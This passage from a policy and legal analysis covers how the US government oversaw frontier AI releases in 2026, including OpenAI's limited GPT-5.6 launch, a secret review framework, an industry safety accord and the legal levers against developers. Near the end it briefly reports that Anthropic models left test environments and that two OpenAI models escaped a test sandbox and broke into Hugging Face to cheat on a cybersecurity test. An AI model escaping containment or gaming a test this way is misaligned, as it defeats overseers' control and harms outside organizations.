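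OpenAI's own tests partly support that description. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, was competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of exploiting software flaws while producing about a third as much text. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but didn't produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI concluded that Sol fell short of the company's highest cyber risk level. OpenAI had also used more than 700,000 hours of computing, measured on Nvidia's A100 chips, on automated attempts to find universal jailbreaks.

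The limited release of GPT-5.6 began on June 26, the day of Lutnick's first letter to Anthropic. OpenAI gave access to about 20 partners, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Stack. This list was much shorter than the one for Mythos 5, even though OpenAI had built GPT-5.6 for general use.

Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the list. OpenAI wrote publicly that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government", which could mean only that it sent officials the names. But Sam Altman had told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). Altman's message is probably more reliable, since he was explaining to employees why their launch had changed, and other press accounts also describe the partners as government-approved.

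OpenAI complied, but said in its announcement that it did not believe this kind of process should become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, developers and people defending computer systems. It accepted the limit as the fastest route to a wide release. In late June administration officials also urged Meta, the only major US developer without a testing agreement, to begin submitting its models, according to the Deccan Herald.

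CAISI then tested GPT-5.6 further, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer CAISI's questions, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports. OpenAI opened the models to the public on July 9, 13 days after the limited release began. Altman said that day that the company had made "many changes" during its talks with Lutnick, Bessent and other officials (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). He did not describe any of the changes, whereas Anthropic had published what it changed in Fable 5 and what it had promised.

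### "Approve" and "no such permission"

Officials gave conflicting accounts of their role in the two releases. When Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, Lutnick posted that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". A source told Axios that he had also wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved GPT-5.6. OpenAI said government leaders had given it a green light before the July launch.

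The White House rejected that description. An official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies". The official cited the June executive order and called all testing and meetings voluntary. According to Axios, the White House also said it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision.

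Both statements can be legally accurate. Anthropic needed a license to serve foreign users until Commerce withdrew the requirement, so Lutnick did have a decision to make, though "approve Fable 5" overstates it, judging by the letter. OpenAI was under no such requirement and could lawfully have launched GPT-5.6 in June. Instead, it waited, changed its models and launched after officials were satisfied, as a company that needed permission would. The dispute over whether this amounts to licensing grew in the autumn.

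The White House also had reasons to avoid the word "approve". It had promised that its review process would not become a licensing system, and a government that approves a model shares the blame if someone later uses it for a serious attack. OpenAI had an incentive to use the word, because government approval reassures customers.

Given the denial, officials who later wanted GPT-5.6 withdrawn would have no permission to cancel. They also have no published list of promises to enforce, so they would have to ask OpenAI again or find a legal power to compel it.

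## August to December 2026: an unpublished framework and a signed accord

When OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public in July 2026, officials were still writing the review framework that Executive Order 14409 had called for a month earlier. They finished it around the August 1 deadline. The framework covers release, but the White House has not published it and has shown it only to companies it chose to brief. On September 29, President Trump and executives of six companies signed a public accord on AI safety, which deals with how companies control their models internally and hardly covers release.

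### What outsiders know about the framework

A White House official said on August 3 that the framework was complete, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day, the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), a White House office, went through the text with staff from more than ten companies, including those three, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies present agreed to the arrangement. The text may still have been open to change, as participants were discussing whether to meet again to settle details, according to 高 (2026), *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

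Most public knowledge of the framework's contents comes from people briefed on the meetings, who spoke to Axios. By their account, a covered frontier model is a closed-source model (one whose weights the developer keeps private) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During a review of up to 30 days, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it, and log everyone who did. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Testers would then see roughly what customers would get, but there would be little time to fix flaws before launch.

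If this account is accurate, the framework is broader than the June order in one respect, because "national security risks" could include dangers other than hacking.

The framework is also narrower because it leaves out open-weight models entirely. It reportedly includes a statement that nothing in it restricts open models once they have been released. Testing before release matters most for these models, since nobody can recall them afterward. One argument for leaving them out is that a review could slow American developers while their Chinese competitors publish weights without one. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who favors open models, met Trump and Lutnick the week before the briefing, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), though that doesn't establish that he influenced the exclusion. The exclusion may not last, since the Daily Signal's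 *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* reported that officials were considering extending the framework to cover them.

Bessent, Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, jointly led the work on the review, and no single office runs it. The government's own testing center, CAISSI (formerly CAISI), has no permanent leader, and officials recently asked it to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press. Critics worry that the White House could tone down the center's findings to please the industry. Others hope that being closer to the president will bring the center more money.

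Outsiders still don't know several things that determine how much power the framework gives officials:

- which companies have joined, and whether they can leave
- how capable a model must be before the framework covers it
- whether officials can extend the 30 days or object to a launch if the tests go badly
- who qualifies as a trusted partner, and whether a foreign government can be one

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, also asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. Google DeepMind has promised British testers priority access to its frontier models, so such a rule could keep the company from fully honoring both agreements.

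### The fight to publish it

Shortly before the August meeting, five Democratic senators wrote to the White House. They asked what standards officials used to evaluate models and questioned the basis for the export restrictions on Anthropic. 高 reports that they wanted Congress to write public rules to replace what they saw as improvised and changing instructions.

Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* describes a worry in the industry that secrecy will also keep firms left out of the briefing from volunteering, because they know too little about the terms.

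De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that a security review before release is reasonable but argues that officials could safely publish much of it. Export rules have long included public thresholds, such as key lengths for encryption, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. She proposes a similar public threshold for AI, based on computing power or capability.

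Her comparison works better for some measures than for others. A company can check its own product's key length, but it has to run a test to measure a model's hacking ability. If the government published its test, developers could train models to do well or badly on it. A threshold for computing power would be easy to publish and check, but a model can become more capable without using more computing power. These difficulties may justify keeping the benchmark secret, but they don't explain why companies can't read the rules on deadlines, appeals and leaving the agreement.

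On September 9, more than two dozen organizations from the left and right asked Trump to release the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) concedes that there might be legitimate reasons to withhold parts of it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy had already requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued four agencies on September 1. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argues that the records would lose their value within weeks because new models were already going through the review. The group's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) reports that Arthur Rothrock, whose company had sued over the June export order, filed a declaration in support.

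The government responded to Protect Democracy's request in mid-September with 132 pages that revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. On October 30, the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, despite a September agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

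The government refused to release the records but had to describe each one it withheld. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes the list. The framework, titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", is seven pages long and dated July 31. The only legal authority the government cited for it was a draft executive order from May 24, nine days before Trump signed the final version. The draft included discussion between ONCD and the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, about agencies' powers. A truly voluntary process may need no further legal authority, since officials can ask for anything a company is free to refuse.

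The government's explanation for the secrecy seems to have changed. In August, the White House official told Axios that the administration would not "broadcast" things just because they were unclassified, which implied that the framework was unclassified. In October, the government relied partly on an exemption for classified national security records and warned that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". Officials may have classified the document since August, or it may contain the secret threshold for covered models. But a secret threshold would justify blacking out a passage, not withholding all seven pages. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's grounds for withholding the document by early November.

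### Model releases after July

The other 28 withheld records directly concern how companies released their models. They are emails and one Commerce Department letter to AI developers, dated June 25 to September 17. They identify trusted partners that Bot Mutiny's summary describes as "cleared for pre-release access to a covered model". The government had chosen these partners from confidential customer lists submitted to ONCD.

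June 25 was the day before OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6, and the Commerce letter may be the one of June 26 that named partners for Mythos 5. If so, officials were clearing customers more than a month before the framework existed. They were still clearing them seven weeks after completing the framework. The customer lists also suggest that a company proposes names and officials decide which to clear. That is closer to what Sam Altman told staff about GPT-5.6 than to the joint selection described in the June order.

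The list of records does not identify the models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra around the time of the coalition's letter, and Semafor notes that the model's release increased the pressure to publish the framework. The September emails could concern Astra, but the dates alone don't establish that officials tested it, limited it or cleared it. The dates are even weaker evidence about Google's Gemini 4 Argon or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

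All three developers had agreements that let the government test models before release. Forlini (2026), in *Baffling*, reports that Google had already shared a more specialized model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, before launching it. Anthropic's June promise to give government testers early access applies to Fable 5.2 only if that model materially advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security.

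None of these agreements requires a company to announce that officials asked it to delay a release. If a developer holds a model back, customers cannot tell from the delay whether the reason was the company's own safety review or a request from the White House. The public learned of the government's request about GPT-5.6 because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

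Under an ordinary licensing system, the law forbids an activity unless an official permits it. No federal law forbids releasing a frontier model without permission, so critics of the administration base their argument on how the process works in practice.

Adam Conner, who wrote both the Center for American Progress article and the Lawfare one, concedes that no single step created a licensing system. Conner argues that the steps together did, because the administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can use it. In the article's hypothetical examples, officials could secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart, or hold back one company's model while letting a competitor in which the president's family had invested go ahead. Conner accepts that the action against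 Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but objects to one president holding this power without a law from Congress, published rules or court review.

Dean Ball had reached a similar conclusion on June 26, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). Ball, who had proposed voluntary testing only a month earlier, complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get its model approved. In that respect the arrangement is worse than a formal license, because an applicant for a license can usually read the conditions and appeal a refusal. Officials and the briefed companies may have learned the requirements from the August framework. But if the leaked definition is accurate, even a company that has read the text may not know whether its model counts as state-of-the-art.

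The administration responds that participation is voluntary. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that officials have stressed this repeatedly and present the process as a way to balance American leadership in AI against the risk of cyberattacks. Officials can also point to the licensing disclaimer in the June order. The exclusion of open models somewhat supports their position, because a licensing system would not normally let a developer avoid review by publishing a model's weights.

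Other officials have made the voluntary label harder to believe. Emil Michael, vice chair of the president's AI task force, said that the government would probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate", according to the Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*. His statement is the critics' best evidence because it attaches a penalty to refusing. No court has tested the legal basis for such controls, but a developer deciding whether to submit a model can't rely on a quick ruling. Fable 5 was offline for almost three weeks, and Commerce withdrew the order before any court could rule.

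The White House could show that the critics are wrong by taking no action against a developer that launched a covered model without offering it for review, but large companies have little reason to test whether it would.

### The September accord

The president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft has a testing agreement with the Commerce Department but is not part of the accord. Meta signed the accord, although it had no testing agreement in late June.

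The signatories committed to four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment, and that keep it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and sees that problems are fixed.
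3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the other three layers and ensures that problems are fixed.

The language on hacking followed a series of accidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models left test environments and got into other organizations' systems, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

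Under the accord, auditors assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". The company decides what its controls are intended to do, so weak controls would pass if they worked as designed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* counts the free choice of auditor as a strength, because it avoids a system of government-licensed inspectors. That free choice also lets a company choose a lenient auditor.

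None of the four layers gives the government a model to test, delays a launch or requires a company to withdraw a model. The duty to fix problems comes closest to requiring withdrawal. A company might have to switch off a hosted model if it had no other way to fix a dangerous fault, but its own board committee would decide that.

The accord includes no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" but acknowledged that it was not legally enforceable, according to Financial Express' *Trump renames AI to ‘Super Intelligence’*. He also said that the companies would be "policing each other", but the accord gives them little means of doing so. No signatory may inspect another, and their main joint task is to meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. The companies accepted that, in time, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

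Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, compares the accord with the White House commitments of 2023, which also relied on companies to monitor themselves. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 commitments, told him that the Biden administration knew voluntary pledges would not be enough and followed them with an executive order. Sanger argues that the summer's accidents make self-monitoring less credible, because the companies mostly discovered them only after they happened. He sees one improvement on the 2023 commitments, a promise to embed outside experts who can blow the whistle during development. However, the accord's clause on outside auditors mentions neither embedding nor whistleblowing, so an auditor who visits once a year might satisfy it.

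### The December timetable

The September text had no deadlines. On December 3, members of the president's AI task force met the six signatories and set some, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor. It must also announce what the White House statement calls "a roadmap and timeline" for technical controls on its models. The statement is quoted in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. By January 31, 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for its controls, and its board committee "will aim to" meet to review compliance with the accord.

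These dates make some breaches easy to identify. A company without an auditor on January 1 will have missed a deadline it agreed to. But outsiders might not find out, because the statement requires companies to announce the roadmap but not the auditor's name or findings. Auditors are also due a month before the minimum standards, so they may at first have little to measure a company against. The board only aims to meet by the end of January, so it would not break a promise by meeting in March.

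### How the three arrangements compare

The framework, the accord and Lutnick's June 30 letter to Anthropic cover different companies and ask for different things.

| Arrangement | Companies | Main duty | End date | Stated consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August framework | Participants unpublished | Let the government review covered closed-source models for up to 30 days before release | Unknown | Unknown |
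| September accord | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia | Maintain four layers of internal and outside control | None given | None |
| June 30 letter | Anthropic | Address security risks, work with the government on protocols, report malicious activity | None in the published passages | Commerce may reconsider requiring a license |

The framework may be less voluntary for Anthropic than for its two main competitors, OpenAI and Google, because of Anthropic's letter. In it, the company promised to work diligently with the government on protocols for future models, and a process for reviewing models before release looks very much like such a protocol. If Anthropic stopped submitting models, Commerce could argue that it had failed to keep its commitments and reconsider the license requirement on Fable and Mythos. OpenAI and Google have made no comparable published promise, so officials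 would have weaker grounds to object if they stopped submitting theirs.

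## What the government can do if a company breaks its terms

Breaking a promise to the US government about a frontier model does not make the model illegal to offer. The Commerce Department can restrict a model only under export law, and it can do so whether or not the company has broken a promise. Other parts of government can make the company lose money, contracts and time, but none of them has a clear power to take a hosted model offline because its developer left a testing agreement.

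### What the reservation clause adds to Commerce's powers

The reservation clause in the June 30 letter gives Commerce no new power, because a department can't create a legal power by reserving it in a letter. Commerce's power to require export licenses comes from the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) and the regulations under it. Section 744.22, which Lutnick used in June, depends on what the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) finds about diversion to foreign military intelligence, not on whether a company kept its promises.

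The June shutdown supports this reading. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), Anthropic had given the government a preview of the model and worked with officials to reduce the risks. Commerce imposed the controls anyway. Lutnick's June 30 letter named breach as a ground for new restrictions and his June 26 letter did not, but the law had not changed between the two.

Commerce could try to argue that breaking a commitment in the June 30 letter is unlawful. The US Code's *§ 4819. Penalties* makes it unlawful to violate any "regulation, order, license, or other authorization" issued under ECRA, which would cover the commitments if the letter were an authorization and they were its conditions. The published wording doesn't fit that theory well. Lutnick withdrew the license requirement, so Anthropic no longer needs anyone's authorization to export, and the only consequence he attached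 to a breach was that Commerce might reconsider.

A company takes a greater legal risk if it breaks its terms without telling the government than if it does so openly. Anyone who has made a statement to Commerce relating to an export order must immediately notify the department in writing if any material fact or intention changes. Anthropic made its promises while trying to get an export order lifted. If it decided in January to end early access but didn't tell Commerce until a launch in March, the department could accuse it of having violated this duty for two months.

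Anthropic would have a reasonable defense. The duty supports a ban on misleading Commerce during an investigation, in export documents or in connection with an export, and a promise about testing future models may fit none of these. The outcome would depend on what the company told Commerce in writing, which neither side has published. Even if Commerce won, Anthropic's offense would be failing to say that early access was over. It could have sent Commerce a letter saying so and still released the model lawfully.

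An export license would have bound Anthropic more tightly. Suppose that in June Commerce had kept the license requirement and granted Anthropic a license on the condition that it report malicious activity within 48 hours. Under BIS rules, a license holder is responsible for all of the license's terms and conditions. A late report would violate the license, and therefore ECRA, even if Commerce found no new risk. BIS could also revoke the license without notice, which would make every later export illegal. If Anthropic had made a false statement to get the license, the license would be void from the day BIS issued it.

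Lutnick gave up those remedies when he withdrew the requirement altogether. Under the same rules, license conditions stop binding an exporter once it can export the item without a license, although BIS can still punish earlier violations. Anthropic's informal promises probably don't have more lasting legal force than formal conditions.

### A worked case: the next model launches without early access

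Suppose that in January 2027 Anthropic tells the Commerce Department it will no longer give government testers early access, and in March it releases a new hosted model, clearly more capable than its earlier ones, to users worldwide.

On launch day, Anthropic has broken its commitment to give the government early access to models this advanced, but it hasn't broken any law. The model has never needed an export license, because the June 12 letter named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The reservation clause refers to "reimposing" a requirement, which Commerce can't do to a model that never had one. The White House couldn't cancel the launch under its June 2026 executive order either. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the order invokes no statute and argues that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit system that lacked a statutory basis.

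If Anthropic calls its new model Fable 6, it could be unclear whether the June 30 letter covers it. In that letter Lutnick lifted the requirement for "the Mythos or Fable models", a looser phrase than the one he used on June 12. Commerce could avoid the confusion by sending another letter that names the new model.

#### What Commerce would have to find

Commerce could send a second letter under section 744.22 only if it found an unacceptable risk that the new model would reach military intelligence in China, Russia or another listed country. The missing tests alone would not establish that risk. Commerce's best argument would be that officials had relied on early testing to judge the risk, that without it they could not tell whether the safeguards would stop a Russian intelligence officer, and that they should not have to wait for an attack to find out.

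That argument would be strongest on launch day. Afterward, the government's testing center could open an account and test the safeguards as any customer can. Within a few weeks, officials would probably have either found some evidence that the safeguards were weak or looked and found none. They would still lack the version with reduced safeguards that developers often give testers, so they would know less about what the underlying model could do.

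Section 744.22 does not require Commerce to publish its finding or show it to Anthropic beforehand. In their June 2026 letter, published by Rep. Liccardo's office, four House members asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind his decision and the names of the agencies and contractors that prepared them. On August 3, five senators asked how companies could challenge a restriction or have it reconsidered, according to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026). If Commerce instead used its ECRA power over emerging technologies, it would face the same objection about public comment as in June.

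#### What a second letter would stop

As soon as it received the letter, Anthropic would need a license for any export of the model, and BIS would presume against granting one. Commerce interprets export law to count any use of the model by a foreign person as an export, though that interpretation is disputed.

Americans could lawfully have kept using the model in June 2026, and Anthropic cut them off only because it couldn't check its users' nationality. HSF Kramer reports that the company changed its privacy policy during the shutdown so it could collect citizenship and nationality data. If Anthropic has built a reliable check by 2027, it could obey a second letter and keep serving verified Americans. Officials who wanted the model offline for everyone would then need a different legal power.

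Commerce could also name Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in the second letter. That would put more pressure on Anthropic, because customers have built products on those models. But Commerce would need to find that each model poses a risk, and Anthropic's refusal to share a new model would be poor evidence that an old one has become more dangerous.

#### What it could not undo

The letter would apply only to future exports. Earlier exports would remain lawful because no license was required when they took place. Foreign users would keep the answers they had already received, and rivals could continue training their own models on those answers.

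The letter would not make Anthropic resume early access either. Commerce could offer to lift the requirement in exchange for that access, much as it did in June 2026. To enforce ECRA, Commerce can also demand records and "any other information" from companies subject to the act, which might get it Anthropic's own test results. Using that power to obtain a working copy of an unreleased model would be much harder to justify.

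#### The penalties for defying it

A company that willfully violates an export order faces a criminal fine of up to $1 million. An individual, such as an executive who gave the instruction, can also go to prison for up to 20 years. The civil penalty is up to $300,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, so one fine would hardly matter to it. But ECRA doesn't specify how to count violations by an online service, and Commerce could try to count every foreign customer, or even every request, as a separate violation.

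A denial order could do far more damage because it can bar a violator from exporting anything subject to the export regulations, according to BIS's *Enforcement and Protective Measures*. If serving foreign users is an export, such an order could cover all of Anthropic's models, including those no letter had named. BIS can also issue a temporary denial order to prevent an imminent violation, so Anthropic might face one if it announced it would keep serving foreign users.

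Commerce must give notice and an opportunity for a formal hearing before imposing civil penalties. The US Code's *§ 4821. Administrative procedure* exempts most ECRA decisions from ordinary administrative procedure but keeps this hearing requirement. Commerce would therefore have to offer Anthropic a hearing before fining it, but not before sending the letter that made its service illegal.

#### What the company could argue in court

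Since the usual review is unavailable, Anthropic would have to argue that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. It could repeat the objection that using a hosted model is not an export. It could also argue that Commerce had punished a broken promise with a power meant to prevent military diversion. The reservation clause would support this argument, because Commerce named breach there as a possible reason to bring the requirement back.

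The government would reply that Lutnick lifted the June controls partly because of Anthropic's promises, so breaking those promises changed the risk. This is a good answer if the broken promise directly affects the restricted model. For example, if Anthropic stopped reporting malicious activity on Fable 5, officials would have less warning that a foreign military was using it. The answer is weaker if Anthropic withheld early access to one model and Commerce restricted another.

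Anthropic could also claim that officials violated the Constitution by retaliating against it for criticizing them and by acting without first giving it notice and a chance to respond. It made both claims in its lawsuit against the Pentagon, discussed below.

Customers might sue too. Legion LegalTech, which challenged the June order, claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). A plaintiff normally has to show irreparable harm to get a quick injunction, and a small company that depends on one model may find that easier to show than Anthropic would. But the June dispute ended in 18 days. HSF Kramer suggests that a company may get a faster and better result by negotiating than by suing, and a developer losing revenue every day would probably negotiate first.

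### If the deal expires or the weights are public

If Anthropic's promises had an end date and the company kept them until then, Commerce would have no breach or change of intention to cite. The models would stay on the market, though Commerce could still restrict them if it found an unacceptable risk. A licensed exporter is in a much weaker position, because BIS licenses generally last four years and a company that keeps exporting without a new one breaks the law.

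If Anthropic published a model's weights, Commerce could do very little, because the exception for published software would probably put the weights outside the export regulations. Commerce might prevent the release by sending a letter before publication. After that, a letter could at most stop Anthropic from distributing more copies, and the company could argue that Commerce no longer had the power to do even that.

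Commerce would be in a stronger legal position if the developer published the weights in defiance of a letter. ECRA also forbids other people to use, store or transfer an item when they know that someone exported it illegally. American cloud companies would probably remove the weights rather than risk prosecution, but users abroad who had already downloaded them would have little reason to delete their copies.

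### Lost contracts and the supply-chain-risk designation

The government can stop buying from a developer that won't cooperate. It took a harsher measure of this kind against Anthropic in early 2026, though over military use of its models rather than testing. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to allow "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

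President Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk and banned defense contractors from doing any business with it, even non-military business. Anthropic later presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But these actions didn't keep any model off the market. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and released Fable 5 in June while it was still fighting the designation in court.

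The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On August 27 the California court ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. It found that officials had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it due process under the Fifth Amendment, and violated the procurement statute. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum, which officials had written after taking two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The court accepted that the Pentagon could choose whichever AI supplier it liked, but held that the much broader measures meant to make an example of the company were unlawful.

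The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which was reviewing the designation under the other statute, ruled against Anthropic on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth had not exceeded his powers under that statute or the Constitution, because weighing the risks of a new technology was his responsibility. One judge dissented. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November.

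Both rulings would matter in a dispute over a second export letter. The California court inferred officials' motives from what they said and did. Days before calling Anthropic a threat, Hegseth proposed using a law that would have treated it as essential to national security, and the Pentagon kept negotiating a contract with it afterward. If agencies kept relying on a model that Commerce had just called too risky for foreigners, Anthropic could point to a similar inconsistency. The government would reply that cleared American officials pose no diversion risk. A company that only stopped sharing models would also have a weaker retaliation claim than one that officials had punished for public criticism.

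On due process, the California court found that the Pentagon had shown no urgent reason to act before hearing from Anthropic. Commerce could more plausibly claim urgency over a model that foreigners were already using. That claim would be weak in the worked case, because Anthropic gave two months' notice that it was ending early access. The appeals court's deference on national security would help Commerce more, especially if the case came before judges in Washington.

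### The Defense Production Act

At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth warned that the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide its models without restrictions. As of July 2026, Trump had not invoked the act, according to Axios.

The act helps the government obtain goods, services and information that it needs for national defense. In the worked case, it might let officials replace some of the access Anthropic had withdrawn, for instance by demanding the company's test results, as Biden's 2023 order did. Ball and Frazier doubted that officials could also demand the model. The act is poorly suited to stopping a release, because officials would have to argue that a power to direct supplies toward national defense includes a power to keep a product from everyone else. No court has accepted that argument for an AI model.

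### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including false claims about a product's safety. In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

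To treat a broken promise to the government as deception of customers, the FTC would have to show that the company's statements were likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their decisions. Anthropic published its June commitments on its website, so customers could have relied on them. A small accounting firm, for example, might have chosen Anthropic because it believed that government testers examined each major model before release. If Anthropic dropped the testing but left the promise online, the FTC would have a reasonable case. The case would be weaker if Anthropic announced the change before launch, because customers would know what they were buying.

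The FTC settles many such cases through a consent order, in which a company accepts binding duties, often for 20 years. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated a 2012 order on privacy. An AI developer that signed a consent order promising outside tests would be legally required to arrange them. No agreement with CAISI has clearly created such a duty.

Consent orders have occasionally forced companies to delete models. In 2021 the FTC required Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete the face-recognition models it had developed from users' photos. Deletion addressed the alleged wrong, which was tied to the use of those photos to build the models. A frontier developer that misled customers about government testing could more simply correct its claims or have the tests done. The FTC can ask a court for an injunction, which is faster, but its investigations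 usually take many months, and users would normally have the model throughout.

### California's suit against OpenAI

States can act under their own laws, whatever a company has agreed with the federal government. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had told the models to do this. They did it to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to Spencer Fane. California sued OpenAI on November 16. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*.

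The allegation concerns harm that OpenAI should have foreseen, so the state doesn't need to prove that the company broke a promise to a federal agency. One of the two models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released earlier that month after federal officials were satisfied with it. OpenAI would have trouble using the officials' satisfaction as a defense, because the White House has insisted that it neither approved nor disapproved the release.

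Because the break-in happened during an internal evaluation, the case may affect how OpenAI tests models more than which ones it sells. A judge who found a public model dangerous could in principle restrict it, but the state would first have to prove its case or persuade the judge that the danger was too urgent to wait for a trial.

### When a request becomes unlawful coercion

Officials may get what they want without using formal power. They can lawfully ask a company to withdraw a model, as they asked Anthropic to do in June, and criticize it if it refuses, but they cannot lawfully use threats to suppress speech.

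The Supreme Court explained the difference in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo, then New York's chief financial regulator, had urged banks and insurers to reconsider their ties to the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group. The NRA alleged that she had also privately offered to overlook unrelated violations by the insurer Lloyd's if it stopped doing business with gun groups. All nine justices agreed that, if the allegations were true, Vullo had violated the First Amendment. An official can't threaten legal sanctions to punish or suppress views she dislikes, even when she makes the threat to a third party. To decide whether a request amounts to a threat, courts consider:

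- the official's wording and tone
- whether the official has power over the recipient
- whether the recipient understood the request as a threat
- whether the official mentioned adverse consequences

On these factors, the government's demand to Anthropic on June 12 looks more coercive than its request to OpenAI two weeks later. Anthropic says the demand came with a 90-minute deadline, and Lutnick had an export power that he used the same afternoon. The two White House offices that asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 had no comparable power, and there is no published account of them threatening the company. However, OpenAI had good reason to consider Anthropic's experience when it decided how to answer.

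Anthropic would still have to connect the threat to speech. Officials said on June 12 that they were worried about national security, and officials may warn a company that they will use a lawful power against a real danger. A developer would have a much stronger case under *Vullo* if officials had threatened to impose export controls unless it changed a model's political answers or stopped criticizing the president. A threat to use export law where it doesn't apply could be unlawful for a different reason, but the company might have to refuse to comply and wait for a formal order before a court would rule on it.

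Giving in also makes coercion harder to prove. OpenAI publicly called the limited release its fastest route to a wide one, and the government could quote that as evidence that OpenAI made a voluntary business decision.

The table compares the levers as they stood in early December 2026.

| Lever | Trigger | Speed | Effect on a release | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
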